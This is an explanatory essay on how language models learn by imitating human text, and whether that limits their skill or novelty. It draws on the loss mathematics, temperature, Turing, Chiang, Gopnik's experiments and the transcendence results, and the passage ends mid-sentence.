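# Language models as imitators of human text: what this limits in their outputs

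## How language models learn from human text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by fitting the network to an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion words and word-pieces.

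People wrote most of the text that language models are trained on. Some commentators argue that a model therefore cannot be better than those writers, or can only repeat what they have already written. Some also worry that models trained on other models' writing must get worse. Whether any of this follows depends on what training does.

### Predicting the next token

Given the opening "So long and thanks for", a language model returns a probability for every item in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin keep their example readable by using a vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The items in a real vocabulary are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while the German "Trägheit" takes three.

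To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities. After "So long and thanks for all", for example, the probability of "the" is 0.77. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a special end marker. Language models produce exam answers, poems and computer programs in this way.

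Predicting the next word well takes much more than spelling and grammar. To predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin's list of such sentences also includes "The professor said that", after which a model may learn to predict "he". Knowledge and prejudice both help with prediction, and the training does not separate them.

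The textbook compares training to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. One player guesses a hidden text piece by piece, and the other corrects each wrong guess. In training, each correction also changes the model's parameters slightly to make the right token more probable in that context.

### The loss and where it is lowest

The size of that change depends on a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

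$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average.

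A tiny case is enough to show where this leads. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do". Suppose a model gives "am" the probability *q* after "I", and "do" the rest. Its average loss at this point is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-q)$$

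The loss is 0.693 for an even split (*q* = 0.5) and falls to 0.637 at *q* = 2/3. It then rises to 0.838 at *q* = 0.9 and 1.54 at *q* = 0.99, so near-certainty about the more common word gives a higher loss than an even split. The slope of the curve, −(2/3)/*q* + (1/3)/(1−*q*), is zero only at *q* = 2/3, and the curve bends upward everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

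The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. The average loss equals the unpredictability of the data, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data's and is zero only when the two agree.

This formula does not measure truth or quality. If a third of writers misspell a word, the loss is lowest for a model that misspells it a third of the time. The loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a continuation that people use. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls the loss a "coverage metric" because a model gets a low loss only by covering as much as it can of what people write, including the rare parts.

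Counting what follows each passage is feasible in a dataset of three sentences, but most long passages occur only once, and even the whole web is too small to supply useful counts of what follows them. Older n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences, show the problem with relying on such counts. In their chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin build one from four-word sequences in Shakespeare. The corpus contains only six continuations of "It cannot be", and the model produces "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*. The model can do little more than recombine sequences from Shakespeare. It also fails badly on new text, because it assigns zero probability to any four-word sequence missing from Shakespeare.

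Researchers judge a language model on text excluded from its training. To do well, the model must assign sensible probabilities to sentences it wasn't trained on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formally define the aim as approximating the whole distribution from which the training text came. They add that a perfect match would require a prohibitive amount of training text. A program that recites a random training document does not approximate this distribution, even if the copy is exact. A language model therefore imitates human text statistically, and can write sentences that nobody has written before.

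Real models are also imperfect imitators. In training, they always predict from genuine text, even after a wrong prediction, but during generation they rely increasingly on their own output, so small errors accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites a 2020 finding that models' uncertainty starts at the right level and rises as the generated text gets longer.

### Perplexity

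A loss of 0.637 is hard to interpret, so researchers usually report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token and can be read as an effective number of choices. According to *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a model that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1, and one that treats all *V* words in its vocabulary as equally likely has a perplexity of *V*.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. One that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each assigns the whole text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, which gives a perplexity of 1.89. This represents slightly less uncertainty than a choice between two equally likely words, although all three words are still possible. In a more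 realistic test, they fitted three n-gram models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that used word frequencies alone had a perplexity of 962 on new text from the newspaper, compared with 170 for the model that also used the previous word and 109 for the one that used the previous two.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, with lower values meaning better prediction. Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks but, according to the chapter, does not guarantee it. For example, a program that always picked the best chess move would have high perplexity on club players' games because it plays better than they do.

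### Sampling and temperature

A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token, and someone still has to decide how to pick tokens from these probabilities. Always picking the most likely token produces generic and often repetitive text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that drawing tokens exactly according to their probabilities produces weird sentences, because each odd token is very unlikely but there are so many of them that the model picks one often enough to matter.

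The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the program squares every probability, which widens the gaps between them. For "So long and thanks for" the results are:

| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 10 |
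|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Near zero the likeliest token wins every time, and at high temperatures the choice approaches a fair lottery.

A model run at low temperature does not match the frequencies in human text, even if it learned them perfectly in training. If it gives "am" a two-thirds chance of following "I" and "do" a one-third chance, a temperature of 0.5 raises "am" to four fifths. Low temperature can raise skill because it filters out mistakes when the most common continuation is also the best one. It also makes rare words and views rarer.

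### Base models and post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it makes an awkward assistant. Jurafsky and Martin quote early examples from OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued with "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are plausible continuations of a web page.

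Developers therefore train the base model further, which is called post-training. It often begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to many thousands of instructions. The model is still imitating text, and the loss is the same, but someone has selected the examples.

Preference training instead uses comparisons between responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, people or another model choose the better one, and training makes that response more probable and the other less probable. The preferred response need not be good. In one pair in the textbook, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer is false. Such data still seem to help, as long as the preferred answer is better than the alternative.

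Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moves further from imitation. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as how many slices two large and two small pizzas have, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning that no person ever wrote down earns the same reward as familiar reasoning if the final answer is right.

Current chat systems are not pure imitators, because they have typically gone through several of these stages, and many can also call search engines and calculators, which add outside text to the context. A figure in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows one measurable sign of the change from pure imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often its answers were right, but afterwards they matched less well.

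Any argument that starts from the minimum of the cross-entropy loss applies only to a base model sampled at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature or post-training the model removes the argument's premise. The conclusion might still hold after post-training, which starts from the base model and could turn out to do little more than bring out what the base model had already learned, but showing this would take separate evidence.

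### Three claims about imitation

"Language models only imitate" can mean at least three things. The names used here for them are labels of convenience and not established terms.

The *skill claim* is that a model cannot be more skilled than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that because a model's only objective is to match human output, one might expect it to equal a human expert at best. The paper then defines an exception, "transcendence", in which a model's average score on a task is higher than that of the best individual whose data it learned from. Because this definition compares the model with each person separately, a model could meet it and still fall short of what the same people could do together.

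The *novelty claim*, that a model cannot produce what no person has produced, is false if taken literally. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, a base model should be expected to give false dates for at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Many of those false dates will be statements that nobody ever made. The claim is worth arguing about only for output with some value, such as a valid proof or a good line of verse.

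The *degradation claim* is that successive models get worse when each learns from text that earlier models generated. The skill and novelty claims, by contrast, concern a single model.

Any of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, a model might do mathematics as well as the best mathematician in its training text, but no better. The skill claim would then be true of that model, but it would still prove new theorems, as good mathematicians regularly do. Its successors also need not get worse if they learn only from proofs that a checking program has accepted.

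A model that had learned a cardiology textbook, a tax code and a bridge design manual could outscore each of their writers on an exam covering all three subjects, using only answers already in print. This would refute the claim that a model cannot exceed the skill of the people it imitates, but not the claim that it cannot produce anything new. Later models need not get worse either, if they could also learn from the original books. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between skill and novelty. Their chess models could outplay everyone in the training data by averaging away individual blunders, but the researchers state that this is not evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised.

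The first model might surpass the writers it learned from and find new proofs, but later models could still be poor. If each later model learned only from the previous model's unchecked output, it could not learn words too rare to appear there.

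## The claim that language models can only repeat human culture, since 1950

The idea that a machine can only give back what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing quoted her when discussing one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

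Turing thought that Lovelace had described the machine she knew, and that her evidence gave her no reason to expect more of it. To the broader objection that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied that people might be no different, because nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow out of what a teacher told them or follow from well-known principles.

Turing also considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had done his calculations carelessly. He traced the objection to the mistaken assumption that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who has learned the axioms of geometry, for example, does not know all its theorems. A machine that only worked out the consequences of what people had given it could therefore still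 produce something they did not know.

Near the end of the paper, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea of their own, but a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could also respond with a theory, and proposed building one that learned as a child does.

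Lovelace's objection is about novelty. It implies no limit on a program's skill, since a program that follows its author's orders can still beat the author at chess. The objection also concerns explicit orders, and the developers of a language model give very few because training sets the parameters. Modern versions therefore replace the programmer with the writers of the training text.

### Parrots and photocopies

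The best-known modern version of this claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. When people talk, each has something to communicate and some idea of what the other knows. Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model has only the form of the words, and that readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that somebody meant.

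This is mainly a claim about understanding. It also implies that language models can't produce anything new, because a system that only stitches old sequences together can only rearrange them. But it implies little about skill, since a program with no grasp of meaning might still answer more exam questions correctly than the people it learned from. The stitching description is almost literally true of the n-gram model of Shakespeare, but not of a neural network, which can handle sequences that were not in its training data.

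In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to a compressed image. A JPEG file is smaller than the original picture because it discards detail, which software replaces with an approximation. Chiang began with a photocopier that a German construction company used in 2013. The original floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored a single image for labels that looked similar. The copy was sharp, so the error was hard to notice. Chiang explained chatbots' false statements in the same way, as plausible material that fills in for lost parts of the original.

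The comparison has an exact basis, because a program that predicts text can also compress it by giving shorter codes to more likely tokens. The ideal code for a token of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all", with a probability of 0.44, would take about 1.2 bits, and "that", at 0.08, about 3.6. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is the same as shortening the compressed text.

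In his essay, Chiang made one claim about skill and another about novelty. A blurry copy is worse than its original, and he concluded that a blurry copy of unoriginal work is a poor starting point for a writer who wants to make something original. He also noted that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those, and that a program with the rules could do sums that were not in the file. His evidence that language models had not worked out such rules was that GPT-3, a model from 2020, got most sums of five-digit numbers wrong. His conclusion about skill therefore depended on how well one model performed and does not follow from compression itself.

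### Imitation and innovation in children

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues at Berkeley made the claim testable. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries, which gives people access to what others have found out. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as individual agents and debate how intelligent they are. Culture needs imitation to pass knowledge on, but it also needs innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They argue that nothing in the models' training is designed for innovation.

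If that is right, a model should do well on questions about familiar associations and badly on questions that require a new use for a familiar object. In one problem, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Tracing the teapot works, but the ruler doesn't help. In the "imitation" part of the study, participants instead chose the object that goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

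The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. They gave five models the questions as text, at a temperature of 0, and repeated each question with the options in all six possible orders.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes best | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
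| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (XXL) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

These scores are out of date, but their pattern is still informative. Random choice among three objects would be right a third of the time. The oldest OpenAI model in the test, text-davinci-003, was right only 8.9% of the time, so it favoured wrong answers, and Yiu and colleagues report that models chose the ruler. That fits their account well, but GPT-4's score fits it much less well, because it was only nine points below the children's. Both models had learned from human text, so that alone cannot explain text-davinci-003's low score. GPT-4 had also learned from images and from people's ratings of its answers, and the researchers could not tell which of these had helped. The children also had an advantage because they saw animations of the problems, although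 Yiu and colleagues mention ongoing work in which children succeeded with text alone.

The task also does not test the novelty claim taken literally. The researchers had already thought of the teapot, so a model that chooses it shows skill at solving an unfamiliar problem but produces nothing new to humanity.

The second experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs a combination. The word and the machine are invented, so participants cannot rely on what they have heard about light switches. Four-year-olds experimented freely, worked out which blocks were blickets and turned the machine on. The researchers then described the children's results to models including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked, for example, whether the red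 block was a blicket. The models failed to work out the general rule. Some of them cited the team's earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers, so the test was not entirely new to them.

The tasks also differed, because the children chose their own tests while the models read about tests that someone else had chosen.

### The same tests with later models

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 new tool problems and made them harder by adding a second tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a person who needs to carry water without a glass can choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or an irrelevant object. A hundred British adults averaged 85.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 38.7% overall, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 12 points below the adults when it had to name an object immediately.

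When the prompt asked GPT-4o to assess each object before choosing, its score rose to 85.0%, level with the adults. The assessments become part of the text from which the model predicts its choice. GPT-4o wrote that a swimming cap is waterproof and forms a pouch when held upside down. GPT-3.5 also described the cap as waterproof, but often concluded that it could only keep water out. On a problem about sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-4o chose a wig every time and GPT-3.5 never did.

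Gjerde and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o succeeded by breaking objects down into properties and recombining them. They could not rule out that similar problems appear in its training text. Choosing an object from a list is also easier than handling one. Even so, their result removes the main support that the tool experiment gave to the claim that models trained on text cannot go beyond familiar associations.

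Yiu and Gopnik also took part in a new version of the blicket experiment, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which renamed the blickets "nexioms" and let both people and models choose their own tests. Two of the four objects were nexioms. The machine needed both nexioms in one condition and either one in the other. A participant succeeded by naming exactly the right objects and the right rule.

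| | Machine needs both nexioms | Either nexiom is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

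The rule that needs both objects is logically harder because two objects that switch the machine on together leave the cause ambiguous: it could be either one alone or the combination. When either object is enough, a single object that switches the machine on must be a nexiom. GPT-5 did better on the harder rule than the average adult, and when it succeeded it used slightly fewer tests (10.4 on average, against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues note that even strong models generally remained below the top human performers on this rule, but no model could have beaten them, because the paper defines top performers as people who got everything right.

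GPT-5's 24 trials were four repetitions of six arrangements at a temperature of 0, so they are not 24 independent successes. The study included no children, so it did not repeat the original comparison with four-year-olds. Practice may also have helped GPT-5. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles for reinforcement learning, includes blicket problems, so success on one no longer shows that this kind of puzzle was new to the model. But GPT-5 could not have learned from practice which two of the four objects mattered in a given trial, and had to find that out from its tests.

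Another group of adults in the study watched somebody else's tests instead of choosing their own, much as the models had in the 2023 experiment. When the machine needed both nexioms, 45% of this group identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who ran their own tests. Some of the gap between children and models in 2023 may therefore be due to the experiment's setup. The setup is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Samiei and colleagues found that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests.

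### Models as markets and bureaucracies

By 2025 the cultural-technology view no longer depended on these scores. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) restated it in *Science* and added markets, bureaucracies and democracies to the list of comparisons. Gopnik wrote the paper with the political scientist Henry Farrell, who was first author, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a bureaucracy condenses a population into categories. Both lose detail but let people coordinate on a scale they could not otherwise manage. The paper describes large models as doing something similar for culture recorded in text and pictures, and borrows Chiang's image of the lossy JPEG.

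They mainly argue against the belief that larger models will become intelligent agents. They say that models merely sample text, with no conception of truth and falsity, and that making models bigger will not change this. They also expect models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This last point comes closest to a claim about skill, but it predicts where models will be weak without setting a limit on how good they can be.

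Farrell and colleagues concede that models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human" and unprecedented connections between fields. Their own comparisons, such as the one with market prices, support this. A market price is made entirely from human decisions, yet it can contain information that none of the traders has. A cultural technology can therefore produce something that no person has produced. They also saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day seek the truth as people do, although they considered all existing systems very far from it.

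The view has changed little since. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) still calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim is about what models are, and someone could accept it and still expect models to write excellent proofs.

### From human text to new text

Most of these arguments rest on the same inference, that a model trained only on human text can produce only human text. The conclusion is false if "human text" means text that somebody has already written. If a model has just five plausible tokens to choose from at each of 20 positions, it can produce 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different passages. The roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 contain at most about 15 trillion passages of that length, so most of the possible passages cannot be among them.

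The conclusion might instead mean that a model can produce only the kind of thing people write. But learning from examples can give a person or a program a rule that goes beyond the examples. A child who has learned addition from a few hundred sums can add two 20-digit numbers. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of these numbers, so people have written down only a tiny fraction of the answers. Knowing that a model learned from human text is not enough to tell whether it has learned a rule like this or only something that resembles it on familiar cases. That depends on the model and the task. Some researchers go further and argue that predicting text can take more skill than writing it.

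If models could only echo people, they should also echo people's mistakes, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues that used blicket problems, in which the task is to work out which objects set off a machine. The models shared human adults' tendency to assume that a single object is enough. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on problems where one effect has two possible causes. If the grass is wet, for example, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, and people tend to adjust for this too weakly. Most of the models did not reproduce the typical human biases. This is evidence against treating current chat systems as copies of human reasoning, but the models had been through post-training, so it does not show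 what pure imitators would do.

The premise is also out of date for those systems, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains them on the results of automatic checks as well. Farrell and colleagues reasonably count people's ratings of answers as another kind of human contribution. The result of running a computer program is harder to count that way, even though a person wrote the program.

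### How to measure newness

New sentences are easy to produce, so testing the claim about novelty requires a stated measure of newness. At least three such measures are usable.

The simplest measure of novelty is absence from the training text. Researchers with access to that text could count how many ten-token sequences in a model's output do not occur in it, and do the same for a new piece of human writing, since people reuse phrases too. The claim is plainly false by this measure, but the measure is weak because false birthdays and random strings of words also count as novel.

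A stricter test changes the rules of a familiar task so that remembered answers are wrong. Gjerde and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues that used addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 15 is 42 in ordinary arithmetic but 43 in base 9. A model that only recited remembered answers would score near zero in base 9, while one that followed the rules perfectly would score as well as it did in base 10. All the models did worse in base 9, but GPT-4's score fell less than the others', which places it somewhere between the two. The tool problems work similarly, because the familiar association leads to the wrong object.

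The most demanding measure is whether an output is both new to everyone and worth having. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Yiu and colleagues, uses a standard definition of creativity as producing things that are "both novel and useful" in a particular context. Proofs and chemicals can be tested this way. Methods such as a proof-checking program or a laboratory experiment establish that the result holds, and specialists search for anyone who reached it earlier. Another test would be to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it can make that discovery, provided that no later text gets into the training data. This measure is the closest to Lovelace's word "originate", and it is the one to use for judging the mathematical and scientific discoveries credited to models since 2025.

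### Recombining and finding out

Yiu and colleagues defend the cultural-technology view while accepting that imitation involves some novelty. For example, the editors of a Wikipedia entry together produce a text that none of them could have written alone, and someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. But the researchers argue that recombining what people know is different from finding out something about the world. If nobody has tested whether a new alloy cracks at −40 °C, existing writing about alloys may support a good guess, but somebody still has to test a piece at that temperature to find out.

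This is a strong argument about what text alone can provide, but it applies equally to a brilliant metallurgist locked in a library, so it does not show a weakness peculiar to language models. It has less force in mathematics, where Turing's answer to Lovelace still holds. The consequences of known axioms can be unknown to everyone, and finding them requires reasoning but no new measurements.

The argument also leaves open what a model can do once it has access to evidence. The nexiom experiment provides a small test of this, with a measure of its own. There were 32 possible explanations of the machine at the start (16 sets of objects, each with two rules). If *N* is the number of explanations still consistent with the results so far, a test yields

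$$\text{information gain} = \log_2\frac{N_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}}}$$

bits. A test that rules out half the explanations yields one bit, and getting from 32 explanations to one takes five. In each trial where GPT-5 found the right answer, it had chosen its own tests and used the results to establish something that was not in its training text. By the standard that Yiu and colleagues set in 2023, that is finding out and not only recombining.

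The machine was a simple problem, though, with four objects and a definite answer. In most research, nobody can list the possible explanations in advance, and tests are slow, expensive and often ambiguous. Five of the six models also did worse than the adults when the machine needed both nexioms. The experiment supports the defenders' view that contact with the world matters, at least for people. Some of the adults proposed their own tests but saw only the results of another person's tests. When the machine needed both nexioms, 12% of these adults identified the right objects, a smaller share than among those who only watched.

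## How a model trained to imitate people can outperform them, since 2023

In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The claim that a language model cannot be more skilled than the people it learned from usually assumes that imitating a writer takes no more skill than being one. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a kind of list, probably found somewhere on the web, in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" could have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it has to find a factor of 8633 to predict the next number.

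Suppose a model is trained to predict a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A person can factor 8633 by hand in a few minutes. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A model that could do so would have a lower cross-entropy loss on the list than one that could not. The model can therefore keep improving its loss well after it has matched the skill of the person who wrote the list.

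Much ordinary text is, to some degree, harder to predict than to write. Scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, but a model has to guess the result from the description of the method. A poet may spend an afternoon on a line that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky also pointed out that predicting mistakes is different from making them. A tired student can write that 7 × 8 is 54 without trying to be wrong, but to give "54" the right probability, a model must have learned how often students make mistakes and which ones they make.

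### What the loss rewards and what the model learns

Critics accepted Yudkowsky's example but not all the conclusions he drew from it. Their main objection was that what a loss rewards is very weak evidence of what a system will learn. People would gain a great deal by predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. A model has limited parameters and training, so it is likely to improve first where improvement is easiest, for example on spelling, common facts and familiar styles. It may never learn factoring, and Yudkowsky himself had said that GPT models would not factor large numbers.

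The critics also rejected his claim that the models' task is harder than being a human. Brains also make predictions, about what the eyes and ears will receive next, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting all text perfectly. For example, the physicists who found the Higgs boson had to predict what a detector would record after billions of particle collisions. Neither people nor models come close to perfect prediction, so we cannot tell which of them is more capable by comparing how hard their tasks would be to do perfectly.

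Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the argument that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. His critic agreed that this argument was wrong. The training objective does not cap a model at human level, but only testing a particular model can show whether it exceeds that level.

### Guessing the next token and writing well

Models passed people years ago at the narrow task of predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess each next token in passages from the web, showing them the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice helped little. Seven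 people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap arises because people are unfamiliar with how models divide text into tokens. It narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, though this filter also removed rare names, which models predict better than people do. In a second game, 54 people estimated how likely each of two tokens was to be the real continuation. The human perplexity calculated from their answers was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. This result is weaker evidence because most people are bad at stating exact probabilities and some players found the scoring hard to follow.

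GPT-2 could predict text better than people but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one. Knowing a vast number of minor facts also helps with prediction. For both reasons, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that a model can be better than people at predicting text and still be bad at planning.

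One objection to Yudkowsky's argument, which started from the same gap, was that a model's errors accumulate when it writes at length. If it writes in a chess commentary that White has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board, it continues as though this were true. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has seen few examples of how to recover from it.

If a model predicted human text perfectly, its samples at a temperature of 1 would contain the same things as human text in the same proportions, including the blunders. Given the opening moves of a game between two beginners, it would continue with beginners' moves, even though it might need extraordinary skill to get the probabilities of those moves right.

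A model trained to imitate people could outperform them when the text it learns from records something the writers did not have to work out. For example, someone can write a list of 600-digit products and their prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. Given a new product in the same format, a perfect predictor would continue with its factors, which no person could do. The economist Tom Cunningham describes a similar case in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). Suppose a model had found a regularity in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would answer as an astronomer would, with the astronomers' error. But if the prompt were the beginning of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most probable continuation would be the true position, because the writer of such a record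 would have seen it through a telescope. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way.

### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best expert

Most text records what people managed to work out for themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term transcendence for a model that outperforms everyone it learned from, asked when a model could do so on text of that kind. They imagined *k* experts who all answer the same questions. Each is equally likely to have written any given answer in the training data, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). A model with unlimited data, and no limit on what it can represent, reaches the lowest loss when it matches the average of the experts:

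$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Every answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *R* is the average reward over a set of test questions. Taking a sample from the model is equivalent to picking one of the experts at random and asking that person. The model's average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

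The model can't beat the best expert, because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. Within its assumptions, Proposition 1 in the paper proves this limit on skill for a base model at a temperature of 1.

### Voting by temperature

Lowering the temperature amounts to holding a vote among the experts. Sampling at any low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always giving the most probable answer in the mixture does (Proposition 2).

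Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. In an equal mixture of their moves, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 20%. If all three players favour the same blunder, the best move still has a probability of 40%, but that blunder has 60%.

| Temperature | Best move played, three different blunders | Best move played, one shared blunder |
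|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the players' blunders differ, the model at a low temperature is far better than any of them, even though each player got the position wrong more often than right. This works because the best move only has to be more common than each alternative. But when the players share a blunder, the same setting makes the model worse than all of them.

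The percentages in the table use the standard definition of temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T*. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print is different, because it applies the exponential function to the probabilities *q* themselves:

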